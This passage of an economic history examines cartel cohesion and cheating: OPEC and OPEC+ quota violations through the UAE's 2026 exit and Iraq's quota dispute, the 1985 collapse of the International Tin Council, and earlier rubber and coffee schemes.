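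That is lower than either theory predicts. Smith concluded that OPEC is a "bureaucratic cartel", whose members find it so hard to renegotiate shares that they mostly raise and cut output together. He supported this with the finding that members offset changes in outside output more often than changes within OPEC. After Iraq left the quota system in 1998, the share of quarters in which its output moved against that of the other members rose from 31 to 50 percent, the level expected of a competitor, though this covers only 14 quarters. But members may have moved together only because they reacted alike to the same events. Comparing them with outsiders removes shocks that hit every producer, but not those that mainly hit countries with idle capacity or pipelines through the same region.

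### Who exceeds the quotas

Colgan (2014), in *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, compared quotas with the American government's monthly output estimates for 1982 to 2009. The nine main members together exceeded their combined quota in 96 percent of months. Their excess averaged 10 percent, or 1.8 million b/d. (Colgan notes that Smith later put the average at only 4 percent, apparently from the same data but for different years.)

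| Member | Share of months above quota, 1982–2009 |
|---|---|
| Algeria | 100% |
| United Arab Emirates | 96% |
| Kuwait | 90% |
| Qatar | 90% |
| Nigeria | 88% |
| Libya | 83% |
| Saudi Arabia | 82% |
| Iraq (to March 1998) | 82% |
| Venezuela | 77% |
| Iran | 72% |

Members differ more in how far they exceed their quotas than in how often. Between 1995 and 2007, Saudi Arabia exceeded its quota by about 3 percent on average and Qatar by 18.5 percent. Mahdi Rastad, who has studied the violations, said in a lecture reported in Financial Tribune's *OPEC Clout Fading* that small members break their quotas more than big ones. This fits the theory that small producers are the most tempted to cheat.

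Overproduction does not seem to depend much on whether the price is rising or falling. In *All Time Cheaters versus Cheaters in Distress*, Dibooglu and AlGudhea (2007) used a statistical method that allows for different responses to rising and falling prices. Most members did respond differently, but after a price change of ordinary size in either direction, most still exceeded their quotas in the medium to long run.

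Capacity probably matters more. *On quota violations of OPEC members* (Ghoddusi, Nili and Rastad, 2017) presents a model in which each member chooses how much capacity to build. Spare capacity helps a member bargain for a higher quota, so the quota system can encourage members to build more of it. But spare capacity also makes it more tempting for them to exceed their current quotas.

The evidence that members overproduce because they need cash is mixed. Griffin rejected the idea that members produce just enough to reach a fixed revenue, but in nine of ten cases he could not reject a weaker version in which revenue needs influence output. The indebted members of the 1980s clearly overproduced because they needed money, but Qatar and Kuwait also overproduced even though they were rich.

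*A Non-Linear Analysis of the Nature of Quota Violations* (2021), which covers nine OPEC members, finds that their violations also tend to rise and fall together. One member's cheating may prompt the others to cheat, as in tit for tat, or all of them may be responding to the same market conditions.

### Do the quotas hold output down?

Colgan argues that OPEC barely restrains its members and is not a cartel. Frequent cheating is only part of his case, because OPEC could allow for it by setting quotas too low. He also ran three other tests:

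1. Countries that joined OPEC increased output almost as fast in the five years after joining as in the five years before.
2. Changes in quotas explained at most 1.8 percent of the month-to-month variation in the nine members' combined output.
3. Members did not extract their oil significantly more slowly than comparable outsiders. Colgan measured annual output as a share of proven reserves in 42 countries over about thirty years. Members extracted a much smaller share, but most of the difference disappeared once he allowed for reserves per head, investment risk, war and other factors.

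If OPEC doesn't raise the price, its members need another reason to stay. Colgan suggests prestige. He found that members receive diplomatic representatives from about nine more countries than similar oil producers outside OPEC. Kemp and Van Doren (2023), in *Misperceptions of OPEC Capability and Behavior*, also doubt that OPEC sets oil prices, citing cheating and the lack of enforcement.

The test of monthly changes is weaker than it looks because OPEC rarely revised its quotas. By Smith's count, it did so only every seven or eight months on average up to 2002, so most monthly changes in output were bound to have other causes. For every 100-barrel change in quotas, the group's output moved about 15 barrels in the same direction in the same month. This relationship is small but statistically significant, and the estimate leaves out adjustments that members made a month early or late.

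Colgan's strongest test compares extraction rates, but it is imprecise. He estimates that members extract 0.7 percentage points less of their reserves each year than comparable outsiders, but the data are compatible with anything from about 2.6 points less to 1.2 points more. He also calculated that members other than Saudi Arabia produced 6.6 percent less than his model predicts they would have without OPEC. In 2009 that was 1.6 million b/d, or 2 percent of the world market, and he doubted that so little could have a major effect on the price. He is right about the long run, because with the long-run elasticities quoted earlier for oil, withholding 2 percent of supply would raise the price by less than 4 percent. But with the elasticities estimated for a single quarter, the price would rise by about 15 percent.

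Another reply is that OPEC can restrain output as a group even when individual members do not. *An Estimation of the Drivers Behind OPEC's Quota Decisions* (2018), from the Saudi research centre KAPSARC, argues that OPEC's total output stays fairly close to its total target because the group usually makes up for output lost to strikes, sanctions and wars in individual countries. Smith found that members seldom offset one another, but the two findings could both hold if one large producer does most of the offsetting. Smith and Colgan each looked for evidence that Saudi Arabia plays this role and found only weak evidence.

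### The price wars of 2014 and 2020

By 2014 American producers were extracting large amounts of oil from shale, and OPEC had to choose, as in 1985, between cutting output again and letting the price fall. In November it decided not to cut. The price of Brent crude, the North Sea benchmark, fell from about $115 a barrel in June 2014 to less than $30 in January 2016. OPEC was competing mainly with producers outside the group, whereas in 1986 Saudi Arabia was also responding to cheating by other members. In the 2017 model mentioned earlier, Behar and Ritz attribute the 2014 decision to shale, slower demand growth, other supply from outside OPEC and weaker cohesion within it.

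The price war did not drive out producers outside OPEC. American output fell by about 1 million b/d and then recovered. In late 2016 OPEC agreed to cut output by 1.2 million b/d, and Russia and several other non-members agreed to cut almost 0.6 million b/d more. This agreement began OPEC+.

The next price war was inside OPEC+. In December 2019 an opinion column, The Star's *Policing Opec's oil deal risks price crash* (2019), predicted that cheating would leave Saudi Arabia to choose between bearing too large a share of the cuts and raising output to punish the other members. Saudi Arabia did raise output three months later, but because of a disagreement with Russia about terms. As the pandemic spread, Saudi Arabia wanted a further cut, which Russia refused on 6 March 2020. Saudi Arabia then lowered its prices and raised its output to about 12 million b/d. On 12 April the group agreed to cut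 9.7 million b/d, the largest cut it had ever made. Lockdowns were reducing oil use at the same time, so the fall in prices doesn't show how much damage the price war did by itself.

### How OPEC+ monitors its members and makes them repay

OPEC+ measures output using estimates by outside firms and trade publications (called secondary sources) rather than members' own figures, which they have a reason to understate. A committee of ministers compares the average of these estimates with the quotas, and it can embarrass a member but cannot fine one.

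In 2020 the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, introduced a compensation scheme for the group. A member that exceeds its quota must now make up the excess by producing less later, whereas previously it only had to promise to comply in future (Advisor Perspectives, *Cheating game inside OPEC oil cartel*, 2024).

In the earlier two-producer example, if A makes one unit too many, it gains 21.5 and B loses 22.5. If A later makes one unit too few, it loses 23.5 and B gains 22.5. Prompt repayment under such a scheme therefore leaves B no worse off and makes cheating unprofitable. But if A discounts future income by 20 percent a year, as Adelman thought governments short of money do, it profits from cheating whenever it repays more than about six months late. A also repays through a higher price, which benefits outsiders too, whereas over-sellers in the lysine cartel paid the other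 members directly.

Countries have been slow to make up for producing above their quotas. In July 2024 Iraq, Kazakhstan and Russia filed plans to offset their excess output from the first half of that year by September 2025. OPEC's totals, which add up the six monthly excesses, were about 1.18 million b/d for Iraq and 0.62 million for Kazakhstan, or averages of roughly 200,000 and 100,000 b/d. According to the Advisor Perspectives column, the cheats were still exceeding their original quotas in September 2024. Kazakhstan's output rose further in early 2025, when the American company Chevron and its partners finished expanding the Tengiz oilfield. A government can't easily order foreign companies to leave a field idle after letting them invest billions of dollars in it.

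### The United Arab Emirates leaves

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced on 28 April 2026 that it would leave OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May, after 59 years as a member. It had disputed its quota with the group for years. In *The Real Politics Behind UAE's OPEC Exit*, Atkinson (2026) recalls working in 2019 at the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly oil-importing countries. The agency's estimates put UAE output well above the quota, but the UAE disputed them. In 2021 a clash with Saudi Arabia forced ministers to adjourn a meeting. In 2024 the group raised the UAE's quota by 300,000 b/d. Atkinson says the UAE had usually complied before 2019, but Colgan's figures show it over its quota in almost every month up to 2009.

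The national oil company, ADNOC, had meanwhile invested heavily and planned to reach a capacity of 5 million b/d by the end of the decade. In 2025 the UAE produced 3.4 million b/d with a capacity of 4.2 million, according to U.S. government estimates reported in Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026). That left 19 percent of its capacity idle, compared with 20 percent in Saudi Arabia, so the UAE's share of the burden was not unusually large. But if its last quota had still applied once capacity reached 5 million b/d, 31 percent would have been idle.

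This fits the model of Ghoddusi and colleagues, in which a member builds capacity to bargain for a higher quota. It is also evidence that quotas restrain at least some members, since a member that could produce as much as it liked would have had less reason to spend years arguing about its quota and then leave. The UAE also had other motives. Atkinson mentions rivalry with Saudi Arabia over Sudan, Yemen and regional business, and closer ties with Washington.

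In September 2026 the UAE produced 3.917 million b/d of crude, according to the secondary-source figures in MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026). That is 15 percent more than in February and 470,000 b/d more than the quota it would have had in May if it had stayed in OPEC. The IEA's estimate for September was 4.4 million b/d, which would double the excess to about 950,000 b/d. ADNOC called the data wrong but gave no figures of its own. The two estimates differ by about 480,000 b/d, which is as much as the lower estimate of the excess. Estimates of OPEC's output in 1984 also differed by as much as the supposed excess.

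### Separating the exit from the war

The UAE left two months into the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf. The U.S. government estimated that the closure would cut output in May by 3.3 million b/d in Saudi Arabia, 3.2 million in Iraq, 2.0 million in Kuwait and 1.35 million in the UAE. Only Saudi Arabia and the UAE could send crude by other routes. In September every remaining Gulf member of OPEC+ except Oman was still producing less than its quota. Because the war kept their output down, these figures can't show whether they were keeping the agreement.

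The UAE's own increase is harder to explain. Its output in February was about 3.4 million b/d, roughly what its quota would have allowed in May. Almost all of the later increase would therefore have exceeded its quota if it had remained a member. But members often exceed their quotas, and an excess of 14 percent would have been smaller than Qatar's average in earlier years. Rahul Choudhary of the consultancy Rystad Energy told Reuters that leaving had clearly helped. Richard Bronze of Energy Aspects, another consultancy, gave more weight to the UAE's willingness to take risks and restart exports before its neighbours did.

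The war also removed the usual deterrents to leaving. The price was at its highest in years, buyers were short of oil, and the neighbours who might have retaliated could not export the oil they already had. A better test will come when the strait fully reopens, and the result will depend on whether the remaining members keep restricting output.

The remaining members now have to cut their output by a somewhat larger percentage to raise the price by the same amount. Without the UAE, OPEC's share of world crude output in 2025 would have been 31 percent instead of 35, and that of OPEC+ about 42 percent instead of 46. With the long-run elasticities used earlier, OPEC+ would have to cut its output by about 1.24 percent to raise the price by 1 percent, compared with 1.10 percent before. This moderate loss of market power would grow if the UAE expanded production as planned or other members also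 left.

### The stalled capacity review

Iraq could be the next to leave. OPEC+ commissioned its first review of every member's production capacity to set quotas for 2027. The consultants put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million b/d. Iraq and Kazakhstan both objected that their figures were too low, according to Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026), in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*. Iraq's current quota is 4.431 million b/d, as Kommersant's *Семерка ОПЕК+ прекращает ежемесячное утверждение квот на добычу нефти* (2026) reports. Iraq wants 5.9 million, a third more than its current quota and a million more than the consultants think it can produce, so by their figures the new quota would not restrain it.

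At their meeting on 29 November 2026, the ministers postponed the decision. Members can continue talks with the consultants until the end of March, and the group plans to set new quotas on 6 June 2027, or earlier if the market requires it. Delegates said the current quotas would stay in force for the first quarter, but the official statement did not list them. The oil analyst Rory Johnston (2026) points out in *OPEC Takes An Indefinite Breather* that the group did not explicitly extend them. The seven members that had been meeting every month to set quotas will now consult through the monitoring committee, where Iraq and Kazakhstan both have seats.

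The next day, people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that Iraq was considering suspending its membership or leaving, according to Ya Libnan's *Iraq considering suspending OPEC membership* (2026). Reuters had also reported that American officials encouraged Iraq's prime minister to leave OPEC. Iraq's oil ministry denied both reports, according to EconoTimes' *Iraq Rules Out OPEC Exit While Seeking 5.9 Million-Barrel-a-Day Quota* (2026).

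The current quotas may not restrain the group much. Waters, in *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas*, cites Rystad's forecasts for the 17 countries with quotas in the first quarter of 2027. Their quotas total 34.45 million b/d, but Rystad expects them to produce 32.3 million and buyers to want only 28.5 million. The first 2 million b/d of any cut in the quotas would therefore take almost no oil off the market. To prevent a glut, the members would have to agree to cut actual production by about 12 percent while they still disagree about how much each of them can produce.

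## How the International Tin Council ran out of money in October 1985

The International Tin Council, which ran the governments' tin agreement from London, supported the price by buying and storing tin as well as by restricting output, whereas OPEC's members can support the oil price only by producing less. For almost thirty years, many people regarded the tin agreement as the most successful commodity agreement. On 24 October 1985 the council announced that it had run out of money. It had debts and commitments of about £900 million to banks and metal brokers, and its member governments refused to pay them.

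### A price range, a stockpile and export quotas

The first of six successive tin agreements took effect in 1956. Countries joined as either producers or consumers, and each group had 1,000 votes, which it divided among its members roughly by output or consumption. The most important decisions needed two-thirds of the votes in each group. Malaysia held 363 of the producers' votes in the fifth agreement, according to Witzig's *Operation of the International Tin Agreement*, a study for the U.S. Bureau of Mines. Malaysia could therefore block such decisions on its own.

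The Council set a floor and a ceiling for the price and divided the range between them into thirds. An official called the buffer stock manager then had to follow these rules:

| Market price | What the manager did |
|---|---|
| At or above the ceiling | Had to sell tin until the price fell or the stock ran out |
| Upper third | Could sell |
| Middle third | Stayed out unless the Council gave permission |
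| Lower third | Could buy |
| At or below the floor | Had to buy tin until the price rose or the money ran out |

In the early agreements, only the producing countries paid for the stock, in tin or cash. The stock was usually about 20,000 tonnes, or six weeks of world consumption. The third agreement, negotiated in 1965, also let the Council borrow against its tin. According to *Conduct Unbecoming* (Mallory 1990), a legal history of the collapse, the agreement stated that no member would be responsible for these debts without its consent.

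If buying tin was not enough to keep the price above the floor, the Council could impose export quotas on producing members for three months at a time. It based each country's share on its output or exports in the last year without quotas. If a country exported too much, the Council could cut its next quota or make it contribute extra to the buffer stock.

The quotas helped producers more than consumers. If producers held tin back at home, the manager bought less at the floor and later had less to sell at the ceiling. According to Rogers (1990), *The International Tin Market and Public Policy*, the price fell below the floor only twice before 1985, both times briefly, but rose above the ceiling more often. Over the first 23 years, the price was outside the range for 79 months, or about 29 percent of the time.

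The Council may not deserve credit for the other 71 percent. By 1955 the United States had a strategic stockpile of 350,000 tonnes, or two years of world consumption, and it began selling the surplus in 1962. In 1976 the economists G. W. Smith and G. R. Schink argued that these sales had done more to steady the price than the Council's much smaller buffer stock.

Rising prices also hid a weakness in the buffer stock. Rogers explains that a manager who reacts too slowly to a rising price sells all the tin but ends up with cash and a profit, while one who reacts too slowly to a falling price spends all the cash and ends up with tin that is losing value. The manager ran out of money defending the floor price in 1958, but the Council survived because it had no bank debt and still owned the tin.

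### The Sixth Agreement begins in a glut

By the late 1970s the world was producing more tin than it used. Manufacturers had learned to put thinner coatings of tin on steel cans, and aluminium had taken over much of the market for drinks cans. Between 1978 and 1983 production exceeded consumption by about 110,000 tonnes, although export quotas were in force for part of that time.

Tin prices nevertheless rose in 1981, because Malaysia was secretly buying the metal to push them up. The Council raised its price range late that year, during a severe recession. Mallory thinks the secret purchases misled both producers, who kept mining too much tin, and the Council, which set a minimum price it could not maintain. Malaysia admitted in 1986 that it had been the buyer and had lost millions of dollars.

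The sixth agreement took effect in 1982 without the United States, which objected that the agreement was turning into a cartel. Bolivia also stayed out. Its tin lay in hard rock high in the mountains and cost more to mine than any other major producer's, so it had wanted a higher floor price. Governments were supposed to pay for 30,000 tonnes of buffer stock, and the Council was supposed to borrow enough for another 20,000. Without these two important members, the governments paid for only 20,000 tonnes.

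The floor stayed at 29.15 Malaysian ringgit per kilogram from 1982 until the collapse, as McFadden (1986), in *The Collapse of Tin*, points out. To defend it, the producing members cut their exports by almost 40 percent for three years. Three other sources of tin offset much of this:

- Brazil mined 6,645 tonnes in 1979 and exported 14,278 tonnes in 1984, more than a tenth of world exports. It refused to join the agreement because quotas based on past output would have held back a young industry. Its exports rose by at least 4,700 tonnes in 1984 alone, equal to about 70 percent of what the manager officially bought that year.
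- Smugglers in Southeast Asia sold about as much tin as Brazil in 1984. Miners in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia could get around their governments' quotas by sending ore to a smelter in Singapore, which was not a member. Malaysia pressed Singapore to close the smelter, but Singapore refused.
- The United States sold about 13,000 tonnes from its stockpile between 1981 and 1983. In March 1982 Malaysia's minister for primary industries accused it of flooding the market and breaking its promises, as Multinational Monitor's *Tin Producers and Buyers Battle on the International Market* (1982) reported.

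The American sales used up some of the Council's money early on, but they totaled only 740 tonnes in 1984 and 1985. Brazil and the smugglers were a growing problem. The share of world production under the Council's control fell from 74 percent in 1980 to 52 percent in 1984.

### Buying tin with borrowed money

The manager, a Dutchman named Pieter de Koning, bought 51,665 tonnes in 1982, more than a quarter of a year's world consumption. He soon had a lot of tin and little cash. The agreement also limited his holdings to 62,823 tonnes, so he needed ways to support the price that used little money and did not count towards the limit. He used four:

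1. He borrowed from banks, which lent 70 to 75 percent of the value of the tin he pledged. With the loan he bought more tin, which he could pledge for another loan. Rogers calls this "pyramiding".
2. He bought tin forward on the London Metal Exchange, where brokers trade metal for immediate or later delivery. This meant agreeing on a price at once but paying it only on delivery, often three months later. Until then he needed only a deposit.
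3. He arranged "special borrows", in which a dealer bought tin for cash, held it and sold it to the Council for later delivery. The Council paid the dealer interest and a commission. The tin left the market, but it did not appear in the Council's official stock because the dealer still owned it.
4. He sold tin forward without fixing a price, so that the buyer would pay whatever it was worth on delivery. This reduced the Council's holdings on paper without putting any tin on the market yet.

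Members received reports on the stock only every three months, well after the fact, and the reports left out the special borrows. Britain and the European Community tried to get better information in 1983, but the members could not agree on a change. The members did not know what their own employee was buying for them, whereas the usual difficulty in a cartel is finding out about rivals' sales.

### A floor in ringgit and debts in pounds

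The Council set its floor in ringgit, which moved roughly in line with the U.S. dollar, but it traded and borrowed mostly in pounds. The dollar rose strongly against the pound until early 1985. This table shows average prices in the two currencies, with the American figures from Carlin, in *Tin*, a U.S. government price history:

| Year | London price (£ per tonne) | American price ($ per pound of tin) |
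|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 7,086 | 7.33 |
| 1982 | 7,301 | 6.54 |
| 1983 | 8,601 | 6.55 |
| 1984 | 9,212 | 6.24 |
| 1985 (London to 23 October) | 9,481 | 5.96 |
| 1986 | no trading | 3.83 |

Between 1981 and 1985 tin became 19 percent cheaper in dollars but 34 percent more expensive in pounds. The floor price did not change in ringgit between July 1982 and early 1985, but its value in pounds rose from about £7,000 per tonne to over £10,000.

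The fall in the pound made each new purchase more expensive for the Council. But it also raised the value in pounds of the tin the Council already had, so the banks would lend more against it. When the pound recovered in April and May 1985, the tin lost value in pounds while the debts stayed the same.

### Why a buyer with borrowed money fails suddenly

Suppose tin costs £10,000 per tonne and a manager has 1,000 tonnes, no cash and no debt. Banks lend 75 percent of the value of any tin the manager pledges. The manager pledges the 1,000 tonnes and buys 750 more with the loan, then pledges those to buy another 562.5, and so on. The manager ends up with 1,000/(1 − 0.75), or 4,000 tonnes, worth £40 million, and owes £30 million.

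If mines produce 300 tonnes a month more than users want, the loans let the manager keep the price at £10,000 for ten months. Throughout that time, the tin is worth at least a third more than the debt, and the lenders see no sign of trouble. In the eleventh month the manager can't buy the surplus, and the price starts to fall.

| Price per tonne | Value of the tin | Most the banks will lend | Debt | Value left after debt |
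|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £40m | £30m | £30m | £10m |
| £9,000 | £36m | £27m | £30m | £6m |
| £7,500 | £30m | £22.5m | £30m | £0 |
| £6,000 | £24m | £18m | £30m | −£6m |

When the price falls to £9,000 a tonne, the banks ask for £3 million back. To reduce the debt to 75 percent of the value of the remaining tin, the manager has to sell 1,333 tonnes, more than four months' surplus, in a market that has just lost its main buyer. The sale lowers the price again, and the banks ask for more. At a price of £6,000, a manager who had never borrowed would have £6 million of tin and owe nothing, much as the Council did in 1958.

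The tin looked like good security for the banks' loans because the manager's own buying held up its price. The manager could keep buying only while the banks kept lending, so the price would fall if they stopped.

### The last twenty months

In February 1984 an official of the Bank of England warned the London Metal Exchange not to assume that any government would step in if the manager ran out of money. A few brokers stopped dealing with the Council, but most carried on. The Bank did not warn the commercial banks, because it considered lending risks their own business.

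In 1985 the Council could lower the floor, stop defending it, tighten the quotas or ask its members for more money. Canada wanted a lower floor, but Malaysia opposed any cut and had enough votes to block one. The producers did not want tighter quotas, since outsiders might sell more. At the end of March the members compromised by letting the manager trade below the floor without lowering it. Prices on the London Metal Exchange fell as the pound recovered, and the banks asked for more tin as security than the manager could provide.

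In June some traders could not get tin, although the world had far too much of it. They had bet that the price would fall by selling the manager tin they did not yet own, and he controlled almost all the metal they needed to deliver. The extra charge for getting tin one day sooner reached £800 a ton before the exchange capped it at £90.

The Council's executive chairman had warned the members in May that a collapse would leave debts they would have to pay. In September the main producing countries agreed to work out a way to contribute £60 million. One offered an early instalment but never paid it, and the banks then froze the Council's credit. On the morning of 24 October the manager telephoned the exchange to say that he had no money left. The exchange stopped trading tin, and so did the market in Kuala Lumpur.

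### How much did the Council owe?

The Council's auditors put its gross liabilities at £897 million. Most of this was for tin the Council had agreed to buy, not loans, although McFadden writes that it had borrowed over £900 million. The trade news bulletin SUNS (1987) puts the bank debt at about £340 million and says that the Council had also agreed to buy 63,504 tonnes of tin at an average of £8,900 a tonne, or £565 million. Together these come to about £905 million.

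The gross figure does not include the value of the tin. The Council held 52,540 tonnes in its own name, and its forward purchases would have brought the total to 116,044 tonnes. This tin had to be worth about £7,800 per tonne to cover £905 million of liabilities. On 23 October tin was trading at £8,330, so the Council still had about £60 million more than it owed. At £6,250, the price the exchange later used to settle contracts, it would have been about £180 million short, and at £4,000 about £440 million short.

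This estimate is rough and assumes that another 26,845 tonnes, which banks and brokers held for the Council, were part of the forward purchases. The Council had also sold 59,100 tonnes forward, but these sales would not have protected it from a fall in the tin price because the sale price was not fixed.

Other totals measure different things. Rogers puts the debts at over £300 million, which could mean the bank loans alone or the shortfall after the creditors had sold their tin. In 1989 the creditors were claiming £513 million.

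Within weeks the price on the smaller markets that were still trading fell to about £6,000 a tonne, and by March 1986 it was below £4,000. Buyers knew that the creditors might try to sell about 120,000 tonnes, enough for eight months of world consumption.

### The members refuse to pay

In November 1985 the creditor banks offered to lend £550 million more if the member governments would guarantee the Council's debts. The members refused because they considered the loan too expensive and accepting it would come close to admitting that they were liable. The creditors then suggested a new company that would take over the tin and sell it over three years. Governments would put in £200 million, brokers £50 million and banks £20 million. Britain pushed hard for a rescue because it wanted to protect the exchange and the Cornish tin mines.

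Indonesia and Thailand rejected the plan on 6 March 1986, after most members had given it conditional support. Indonesia said its £15 million share was more than it stood to gain. The plan would have repaid banks and brokers but not revived the price support. Mallory mentions that both countries may also have wanted low prices to drive out high-cost rivals such as Bolivia.

The failure hurt the producers. In 1986 Malaysia closed 30 percent of its mines and lost 5,000 jobs, and Thailand closed 40 percent and lost 8,500. Bolivia laid off over 20,000 miners. It had benefited from the supported price without limiting its exports, but its costs were so high that it suffered most when the support ended.

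The creditors sued the member states in London. They lost in the Court of Appeal in *J.H. Rayner (Mincing Lane) Ltd. v. Department of Trade and Industry* (1988), though one of the three judges thought the members were liable. The broker J.H. Rayner and the other creditors then appealed to Britain's highest court, which unanimously dismissed their appeals on 26 October 1989.

In *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (1989), Lord Templeman of the House of Lords gave two main reasons for rejecting the creditors' claims against the member states. First, a British order of 1972 had given the Council the legal capacities of a company, so the Council itself had made the contracts, and in English law only the parties to a contract are liable under it. Second, the creditors argued that international law made the members liable, but British courts can't enforce a treaty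 that Parliament has not made part of British law. He added that if the creditors won, they would all collect from Britain, which would then have to ask the other states for their shares.

The sixth agreement said how members would share the Council's assets and pay its staff when it ended, but it did not mention debts to outsiders. In December 1989 the members agreed to pay £182.5 million, just over a third of what the creditors had claimed, without admitting liability.

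The members may therefore have come out ahead financially. Mallory cites an April 1985 press estimate that the Council's support was worth £500 million to tin producers in 1984 alone. Banks and brokers eventually paid for part of that support.

### Wrong price, too few producers or reckless finance?

Mallory blames the members' conflicting aims first. Producers wanted a high price and consumers a stable one, so the Council kept raising its price range and never lowered it. Mallory then blames the loss of control over supply, followed by the voting rules. Mallory says currency swings and forward trading triggered or worsened the collapse but were not its basic causes.

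McFadden puts more weight on the price range, which stayed fixed in ringgit while tin became more expensive in most other currencies. McFadden also criticises the sixth agreement for leaving the manager's powers unclear, including whether he could trade in futures.

Anderson and Gilbert wrote in the *Economic Journal* in 1988 that the agreement had become a way of defending a price floor above the competitive level. In their view, forward trading helped the manager defend the floor. But his purchases also raised the value of the tin he already held, which made the Council look financially sound enough to buy even more. They also thought the floor might have survived if the dollar had kept rising against the pound.

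Reckless finance better explains the size of the crash than why the price support failed. Without loans, the manager would have run out of money sooner, as in 1958, and the Council would have owed little or nothing. Rogers similarly suggests that a less able manager would have failed earlier, with much smaller debts. A stronger dollar could have delayed the collapse but would not have removed the tin surplus.

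Later prices support the view that the floor was too high. The American price averaged $3.83 per pound from 1991 to 1998, 36 percent below the 1985 level even before adjusting for inflation. The Council's old stocks can't explain the low price, since producers and creditors had cleared most of them by mid-1989.

A lower floor would not have solved the problem of producers outside the agreement, however. In early 1986 the price was below the average cost of production everywhere except Brazil, yet Brazil kept up its output that year and produced 44,000 tonnes in 1988. A lower floor in 1982 would have slowed high-cost mines more than Brazilian ones. The Council would have had to keep lowering the floor, and Malaysia could veto every cut. By 1985 the tin agreement had neither a realistic price nor control of a large share of production. *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (Prest,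 1986) concludes that a commodity agreement needs both.

A book by John Hillman, summarised by the International Tin Association, questions whether the collapse discredits control of the tin market. It argues that the free market that followed also produced extremely high and low prices and coordinated producers and users no better.

### The producers try again without a buffer stock

The later efforts of the Association of Tin Producing Countries help distinguish between these explanations. The association had seven members, including Bolivia, and in March 1987 it introduced export quotas that aimed to cut exports by 8 percent. It had no debts, no buffer stock and no official price floor to defend. Brazil and China did not join but agreed to cooperate.

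The results were good at first. From 1986 to 1988 the world used about 45,000 tonnes more tin than it produced, and by April 1989 the price had recovered to 93 percent of its pre-crash level. The quotas were only part of the reason, because the low price had already closed many mines and demand was growing.

The higher price then encouraged mines to produce more. World stocks grew from 33,200 to 43,200 tonnes during the quota period that ended in February 1990. Rogers reports that smuggling, especially from Brazil, made the quotas hard to enforce. In August 1989 Malaysia accused Brazil and China of selling far more than they had agreed. The two countries produced about 40 percent of the world's tin but were still outside the association, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *World Tin Producers Battle Glut*. The American price fell by a quarter between 1989 and 1990. Thoburn concludes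 in *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement* that sales from Brazil and China did much to make the scheme ineffective.

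## Why some commodity agreements outlasted others

When the tin agreement failed, it had a price floor that could not fall and a large producer outside its membership. Other schemes faced the same two problems under different rules and lasted from six years to more than a century.

| Scheme | Supply covered | Who enforced it | How the limits changed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson rubber scheme, 1922–28 | British colonies, with over half of world exports | Colonial governments, through an export duty | By formula, from the last quarter's price | Growth in the Dutch colonies |
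| Coffee quotas, 1963–89, with a break from 1973 | About 95% of exports at the start | Importing countries | The total followed the price, but shares were rigid | Quarrels over shares and loss of the importers' support |
| Natural rubber agreement, 1979–99 | No limits on output | A buffer stock manager | The price range followed past prices | Producers withdrew |
| Texas oil limits, early 1930s–1972 | With other states, 80% of American output | State regulators, backed by federal law | Regulators reset them regularly | Spare capacity ran out |
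| De Beers diamond system, about 1890–2000 | Most of the world's rough diamonds | One company that bought and resold the stones | The company decided | New mines sold elsewhere |

### Rubber growers the British could not tax

By 1919 Malaya exported more rubber than the rest of the world combined, according to EHM's *About rubber*, from a website on Malaya's economic history. The price then fell below the cost of production, and in November 1922 Britain imposed the Stevenson scheme on Malaya and Ceylon. Under the rules described in *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods*, a British report from the period, committees estimated what each estate could produce. The estate could at first export 60 percent of that amount at a low duty. Beyond that limit, the duty rose until exporting was no longer profitable.

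The Dutch refused to join. British-owned estates in the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, volunteered to follow the limits, but they grew only 25 to 30 percent of the colony's rubber.

The rubber scheme aimed at a London price of 15 pence a pound, when estates could produce rubber for about 10. If the price averaged less than 12 pence in one quarter, the quota fell in the next. If it averaged at least 15 pence, the quota rose by 5 percentage points, or by 10 if the price reached 18. This formula reacted too slowly. Weak buying in 1924 brought the quota down to 50 percent, just before a new low-pressure tyre that needed two more pounds of rubber became popular. Even at 10 points a quarter, a quota of 50 percent would take five quarters to return to 100. The price rose from 18 pence in January 1925 to 56 in June, and estates could not export at full capacity until February 1926. By June 1926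 the price had dropped to 21 pence.

In July 1925 Leo Amery, the colonial secretary, told Parliament he understood that rubber output in the Dutch East Indies had grown, especially among local growers (Hansard, 1925). Rubber trees take five or six years to yield, so trees planted during the 1925 boom produced nothing until after the scheme had ended. The extra rubber that undid the scheme must have come from older trees. Local growers often tapped theirs drastically, without regard for how long the trees would live, according to the same British survey.

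Buyers also fought the scheme. Herbert Hoover, then the American commerce secretary, worked for its repeal and encouraged new sources of rubber under American control, according to Wueschner's *Herbert Hoover, Great Britain, and the Rubber Crisis, 1923-1926*. Britain ended the restrictions in November 1928.

In 1934 a wider rubber agreement brought in the Dutch colonies. It lasted until the Second World War but didn't steady the price. It also restricted new planting, and by 1941 the Dutch East Indies produced more rubber than Malaya. EHM's *The evolving political economy of Malaya's rubber development from colonial times* attributes Malaya's stagnation to planting limits.

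### Coffee importers who turned away the excess

Brazil grew over 85 percent of the world's coffee when it began restricting supply in 1905. The higher price encouraged other countries to plant, and by 1940 Brazil's share had fallen to 55 percent. A very large initial share therefore did not protect a producer that restricted supply alone.

Under the 1962 agreement, importing members accepted only coffee that carried the International Coffee Organization's certificate, a control that Brazil had lacked. Dubois, in *The International Coffee Organization 1963-2013*, puts the initial membership at 32 exporting countries with 95 percent of exports and 22 importing countries with 90 percent of imports. (The World Bank's count, given earlier, is 42 and seven.) A country could still grow more than its quota, but had to store the excess at its own expense or sell it in the few markets outside the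 agreement.

Gilbert (1996) subtitled *International Commodity Agreements* an obituary notice for such treaties. His chapter in Prakash (2011), *Safeguarding food security in volatile global markets*, updates that work and explains why even this arrangement ended.

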